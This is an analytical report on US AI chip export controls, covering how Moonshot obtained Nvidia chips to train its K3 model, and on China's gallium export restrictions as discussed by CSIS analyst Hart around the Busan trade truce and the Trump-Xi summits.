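Moonshot apparently didn't train K3 on Chinese chips, which makes the model weaker evidence against the controls than it would otherwise be. Bloomberg reported, according to The Next Web, that Moonshot used 20,000 Nvidia chips in Alibaba's cloud. Alibaba denied Bloomberg's sources' claim that the chips were H200s, but didn't deny the arrangement. The Information reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that Moonshot instead used two Chinese companies' stocks of Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation that the US bars from sale to China. Neither company reportedly had enough of them, so Moonshot had to link servers in separate data centres.

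Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had bought servers with Blackwell chips and had also used some in Thailand. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026). These versions could all be partly true, since a company short of chips would use whatever it could get.

Twenty thousand H200s are a lot for a start-up but few for a leading American laboratory. At 40% of peak speed, they would do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. Luong's paper puts the training of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in 2025 at 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and that of Grok 4, from the American company xAI, at 5 × 10²⁶. The Alibaba cluster would need about two years to do as many operations as Grok 4's training took.

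Moonshot made up some of the difference with better methods. It says K3's design and training turn compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its previous model's did. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted in The Decoder, credits a small and very talented team with making up for much of the shortage. Such gains don't offset an advantage in chips for long, because American laboratories can read Moonshot's technical reports and apply the same methods on larger clusters.

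Kratsios also accused Moonshot of large-scale "distillation" of Fable 5, meaning that it trained K3 on the American model's answers (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Chip controls can't prevent this, because only text crosses the border. But distillation is unlikely to be the main explanation for K3, because the public version of Fable 5 came out in June and could have influenced only the last weeks of K3's development. Brookings argues more generally that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs' published research contains real innovations.

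Moonshot announced a pause in new subscriptions on 19 July, three days after releasing K3. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said the company had too few chips for the surge in demand. But he thought the main reason was probably that it hadn't foreseen K3's popularity, according to AsiaOne's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that many users also found K3 noticeably slower than its American rivals. An American company that misjudged demand could order more Nvidia chips, but Moonshot could not legally buy the best ones, and the Chinese alternatives had a waiting list.

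### Allen and Ding compared

Allen assessed whether the US can deny China something that China can't replace, while Ding was more concerned with whether doing so is worth the trouble. Both could be right, and K3 is some evidence for each view.

Allen compares K3 with DeepSeek, whose cheap models led many commentators in early 2025 to declare that the controls had failed and that AI didn't need huge numbers of chips. In testimony to the House science committee, he granted "some merit" to parts of the first claim and rejected the second. DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.576 million was the cost of 2.788 million chip-hours at two dollars each, and it covered only the final training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. The chips were H800s, which the 2022 rules allowed, so DeepSeek mainly showed that the first rules were badly written. K3 looks similar, except that it involved rented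 and allegedly banned chips instead of a loophole in the rules. Four years into the controls, one of China's best laboratories still wanted Nvidia's hardware and went to great effort to get it.

Allen's account doesn't explain why this dependence set Moonshot back so little. If a laboratory with perhaps a twentieth of the compute can finish a few months behind, the lead that the controls protect is short, and Ding's doubts about building a strategy on it look reasonable. The Asia Society paper also notes that the gap narrowed while the controls tightened. But this doesn't show that the controls had no effect. Nobody knows how far Moonshot would have got with all the chips it wanted, and Washington loosened some of the rules in 2025 and 2026. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that the decision to sell H200s would, in the short term, help Chinese companies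 make up their shortage of compute for frontier training.

Ding's advice also has a weakness, because it treats spreading AI and restricting chips as separate matters. An economy that uses AI everywhere needs chips to run it, so a chip shortage can slow the diffusion Ding cares about as well as the inventions he thinks people overrate. Luong's small models reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the most demanding work still goes to large ones.

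Open weights complicate both men's arguments. Within days of K3's release on 27 July, other companies were serving it on their own chips. This may even help the US by Ding's standard, which is how productively an economy uses AI. Airbnb already uses Qwen in its customer service, and by that standard it hardly matters that the model is Chinese. Security is the obvious reservation, and US government testers have found DeepSeek's models more exposed to cyber risks than comparable American ones.

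The US could also speed up its own AI development while restricting exports. It can train more engineers without selling Blackwell chips to China. Of the arguments about which restrictions to keep, Allen's emphasis on chipmaking equipment has held up best, because machines are much harder to smuggle than chips and can't be rented through a data centre in Thailand. Patel thinks the ease of renting chips abroad makes part of the controls pointless. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would close that gap by treating remote access as an export, Tom's Hardware notes, though it is unclear how Washington would enforce this in other countries. If the gap is closed, Chinese laboratories should fall further behind, unless Huawei's output grows fast enough to compensate.

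## Hart's own comments on minerals, trade talks and technology

Hart has said more in public about China's own export controls than about any American rule on chips. His main example is gallium, a metal used in radars and power electronics. In a May 2026 commentary, *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, Hart, Funaiole and their CSIS colleague Aidan Powers-Riggs argued that the October 2025 truce had not brought Chinese gallium back to American buyers.

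CSIS also lists a podcast episode with the same title and authors, dated 11 May 2026. It is probably a reading of the commentary, not a conversation. CSIS uses text-to-speech software to turn some of its commentaries into audio, including one on AI export controls published under *Trump Trade 2.0*. A person could also have read this one, since in 2023 Funaiole recorded the summary of *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains*, an earlier report he wrote with Hart and Powers-Riggs.

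### What gallium does and why China makes nearly all of it

AI chips such as Nvidia's consist mostly of silicon, so a gallium shortage wouldn't stop anyone from making them. Gallium matters more for the equipment that powers them. A data centre has to reduce high-voltage electricity to the roughly one volt that a processor uses, and each step wastes some energy as heat. Gallium nitride can withstand an electric field about ten times as strong as silicon can, so the layer that blocks a given voltage can be about a tenth as thick. The thinner layer has less resistance and wastes less energy.

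The same property makes gallium nitride useful in radar. A modern military radar has thousands of small amplifiers, and a gallium nitride amplifier can put out perhaps five times the power of an older gallium arsenide one of the same size. A radar's signal weakens with the square of the distance on the way out and again on the way back, so range grows only with the fourth root of power. Five times the power gives about one and a half times the range.

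Gallium seldom forms its own ores. Refineries recover traces of it while turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and China has the world's largest alumina industry. Hart and his co-authors say years of Chinese industrial policy pushed foreign producers out of the market and left China with 99% of primary (non-recycled) gallium production.

China's gallium monopoly depends more on price than geology, which is a good reason to think others can break it. Desrochers (2026), in *The Middle East war depleted US weapons. Rebuilding will require China's cooperation*, reports that minerals experts consider gallium one of the most promising areas for new American supply, because aluminium and zinc refiners often treat it as waste. The Pentagon is investing in a refinery in Western Australia that would make 100 tonnes a year, while the world uses less than 1,000. Hart and his co-authors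 don't dispute that such projects can work, but they don't expect them to reach full capacity before mid-2027.

### China's restrictions and the truce

Beijing began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, ten months after the first broad US chip rules. Exporters had to disclose how their customers would use the metals, and at first officials approved most applications. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, China's commerce ministry issued a much harsher order. It banned exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to US military users or for military purposes. It also barred, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to anyone in the US. Mining Technology describes the ban as an escalation in response to the new American restrictions.

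Trump and Xi agreed their truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The White House said China would issue general licences, which meant "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". But in November Beijing only suspended the second clause, for about a year. The ban on military uses stayed in force, as the law firm Pillsbury noted, and so did the 2023 licensing rules, so Chinese exporters still need a licence and have to consider whether the metal will end up in an American weapon.

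The suspension was due to expire on 27 November 2026, but three days earlier the ministry extended it to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). In Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser, who ran the China Power Project before Lin, called this an extension of the pause and "not an elimination of China's export-control regime". The truce expires on 10 January, and Washington has announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, so the gallium ban could return within two months.

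### Why the metal stayed scarce

The price of gallium outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its level at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady. If Chinese traders could export freely, they would buy at home and sell abroad until the two prices converged, so the gap suggests that something was stopping them. Hart and his co-authors also cite Chinese customs data showing that exports of unprocessed gallium fell 94% in 2025 and had not recovered by spring 2026. American records show almost no imports from China after March 2025, apart from a shipment of about three kilograms that July.

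The most direct evidence comes from AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers and has operations in China. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, after the Busan truce, AXT reported that it had generally received permits to export to Asia and Europe but none for the US, whose buyers the authorities considered "dual use" customers. Most of the customs figures for 2025, by contrast, describe trade from before the truce.

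The price of gallium is weaker evidence than it looks, because it had more than one cause. Desrochers reports that gallium got cheaper for some months after Busan, then rose by 32% in a month when Iranian strikes on American radars raised the prospect of large military orders. The article also says that China had kept its promise to loosen its mineral controls. That is hard to reconcile with the May commentary unless Beijing loosened controls on other minerals but not on gallium, which AXT's experience suggests is roughly what happened.

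Total US imports of unprocessed gallium rose significantly in 2025, mostly from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, which recycle scrap from chipmaking. Hart and his co-authors say the scrap started out as Chinese gallium, so recycling can't replace Chinese supply for long. Smuggling probably supplied some too. In July 2025 an American company reported that Chinese suppliers were labelling gallium as other materials and sending it through third countries.

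Hart and his co-authors offer four possible explanations for the missing licences and don't choose between them. The ministry may have a backlog or worry about American weapons. It may want to keep gallium cheap for Chinese makers of advanced semiconductors, which the commentary links to AI, robotics and aerospace. Or it may be holding back supply to use in negotiations, perhaps to "extract concessions on technology export controls". This last possibility is the closest Hart has come in print to discussing a bargain over chips.

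AXT's permits for Asia and Europe suggest that a backlog alone wasn't the cause, since it should have delayed everyone. The permits fit the second explanation well, because the ban on military uses never lapsed and an exporter of radar materials can't easily prove where they will end up. The Chinese government's defenders also cite security. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade academy in Beijing, says the controls protect national security and the latest extension shows goodwill. Global Times is a state-run paper, but Washington gives much the same justification for its chip controls. Beijing may well have started with a security rule and then found it useful in trade talks.

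### How much does a gallium shortage matter?

The best argument against the commentary's alarm is that the estimated economic loss is small. According to Takshashila Institution's *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, the US Geological Survey estimated in November 2024 that a total Chinese ban on gallium and germanium could cost the US about $3.4 billion in GDP. That is about 0.01 percent of US GDP. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* acknowledges that some people have played down the danger but argues that China could still use gallium to do significant economic harm.

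GDP is a poor measure of military harm, and Hart and his co-authors base much of their case on defence. They cite an estimate that one THAAD missile defence battery needs about 77 kilograms of gallium. Even at the record price, that much gallium costs about $142,000, while a battery costs more than a billion dollars. Arms makers can therefore outbid almost anyone for the gallium that reaches the market. A shortage would probably hurt makers of phone chargers or data-centre power supplies first, unless the right grade of metal became unavailable at any price.

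Stockpiling may also be more useful than the authors think. Washington has started a $12 billion stockpile of strategic minerals called Project Vault, and the authors warn that large purchases in a shortage would drive prices up further. They are surely right about this year. But new refineries outside China need some assurance that Chinese producers won't flood the market and bankrupt them once they open, and a government could provide it by promising to buy the refineries' output later. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in April that Washington was discussing pricing mechanisms with its partners for a similar reason.

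For the short term, the commentary mainly recommended diplomacy, with American negotiators raising gallium during Trump's visit to Beijing that week and holding China to its commitments.

### Minerals as a bargaining chip

Hart had made the broader argument in Desrochers's Politico article of 9 April 2026. He said that disrupting mineral supplies would add bottlenecks to a defence industry that already struggles to meet demand, and that China could exploit its dominance "in the medium to short term". He called critical minerals Beijing's "biggest bargaining chip" in bringing the Trump administration to the table and getting the Busan agreement.

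Hart was talking about critical minerals as a group, and the timing supports him on that reading. China put controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and broadened them in October, the month of the Busan meeting. Gallium alone can't have been the bargaining chip, because China's ban on selling it to the US had been in force for nearly eleven months before Busan without producing a deal. Tariffs also gave both governments reasons to settle, since at one point in 2025 the tariffs had come close to an embargo.

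In the same article, Derek Scissors, chief economist of the China Beige Book, which tracks the Chinese economy, doubted that Beijing would use its new leverage. He saw no reason for it to "upset the apple cart" when things were going well and Washington was alienating its own allies. Hart had said only that China could use its position, so the two don't flatly contradict each other. If the May commentary is right, Beijing could also keep the truce while approving very few licences, a quieter option that Scissors didn't allow for.

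China's leverage should shrink as other countries build refineries, and they have more reason to build them each time China uses that leverage. Hart allows for this by limiting his claim to the "medium" term, whose length depends mostly on whether the new refineries open on schedule.

### The Trump-Xi meetings

On 31 October 2025, the day after the Busan meeting, Hart and Victor Cha, who heads CSIS's geopolitics department, discussed Trump's Asia trip on the CSIS podcast State of Play. The 30-minute episode, *Was President Trump's Asia trip a success?* (2025), covered whether the trip had met expectations, what was surprising and what it meant for US-China relations. For further reading, CSIS's episode page lists an article by Cha and colleagues on Chinese trade bullying and a report by Hart and colleagues on Chinese shipbuilding. The published notes don't mention chips or AI and don't quote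 either guest, so they don't show how Hart judged the Busan meeting.

Hart gave a partial assessment of the truce five months later. Trump had postponed a visit to Beijing because of the war with Iran, and Bloomberg asked Hart what a second delay would do. In the version the Miami Herald published on 31 March 2026 as *Trump's delayed Xi summit gives US-China irritants room to grow*, he said it would be "diplomatically awkward" and could disrupt the other meetings planned for the year, which could undermine "the relative stability achieved in Busan". He evidently thought the truce had achieved something, though he didn't say whether its terms were good for the US.

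The stability may not have depended on the meetings. The truce had held after the first postponement, and George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Bloomberg that neither side wanted to rock the boat too much. If both governments wanted calm for their own reasons, a missed summit might have caused little more than embarrassment. However, Chen agreed with Hart that meetings between the leaders were the most important thing at that moment.

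Hart's warning was never tested, because Trump went to Beijing in May and Xi visited the White House in September. The new tariff plan followed in November, so regular summits evidently don't prevent new disputes, though they may make them easier to contain.

### AI, chips and the October debate

Hart doesn't appear to have commented publicly on DeepSeek, Nvidia's sales to China, Huawei's chips or the Chinese military's use of AI. His remarks to Bloomberg and Politico don't mention AI or the American chip controls. But CSIS counts 96 press items for him, and an older one may well touch on these subjects.

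Hart's CSIS colleagues have written about minerals, trade talks and technology, but their views aren't evidence of his. CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) collects the think tank's work on the year's first two meetings, including a report on AI governance by Christopher Collins and Aalok Mehta. In the same collection, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi argue that the May summit revealed little progress on AI, cyber operations or export controls. The only piece there credited to Hart is a satellite study of China's military base in Djibouti.

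The China Power Project held its annual debate conference on 28 and 29 October 2026. According to the summary on its website, which doesn't name the topics or speakers, experts on two panels debated "core issues underpinning China's power". CSIS lists the event among Hart's work, so he presumably had some part in it, but there is no indication of what he did or whether AI came up. At the previous conference, he moderated a debate on whether China is working with Russia, Iran and North Korea as an "axis" against the West, according to CSIS's *China's Power* (2025).
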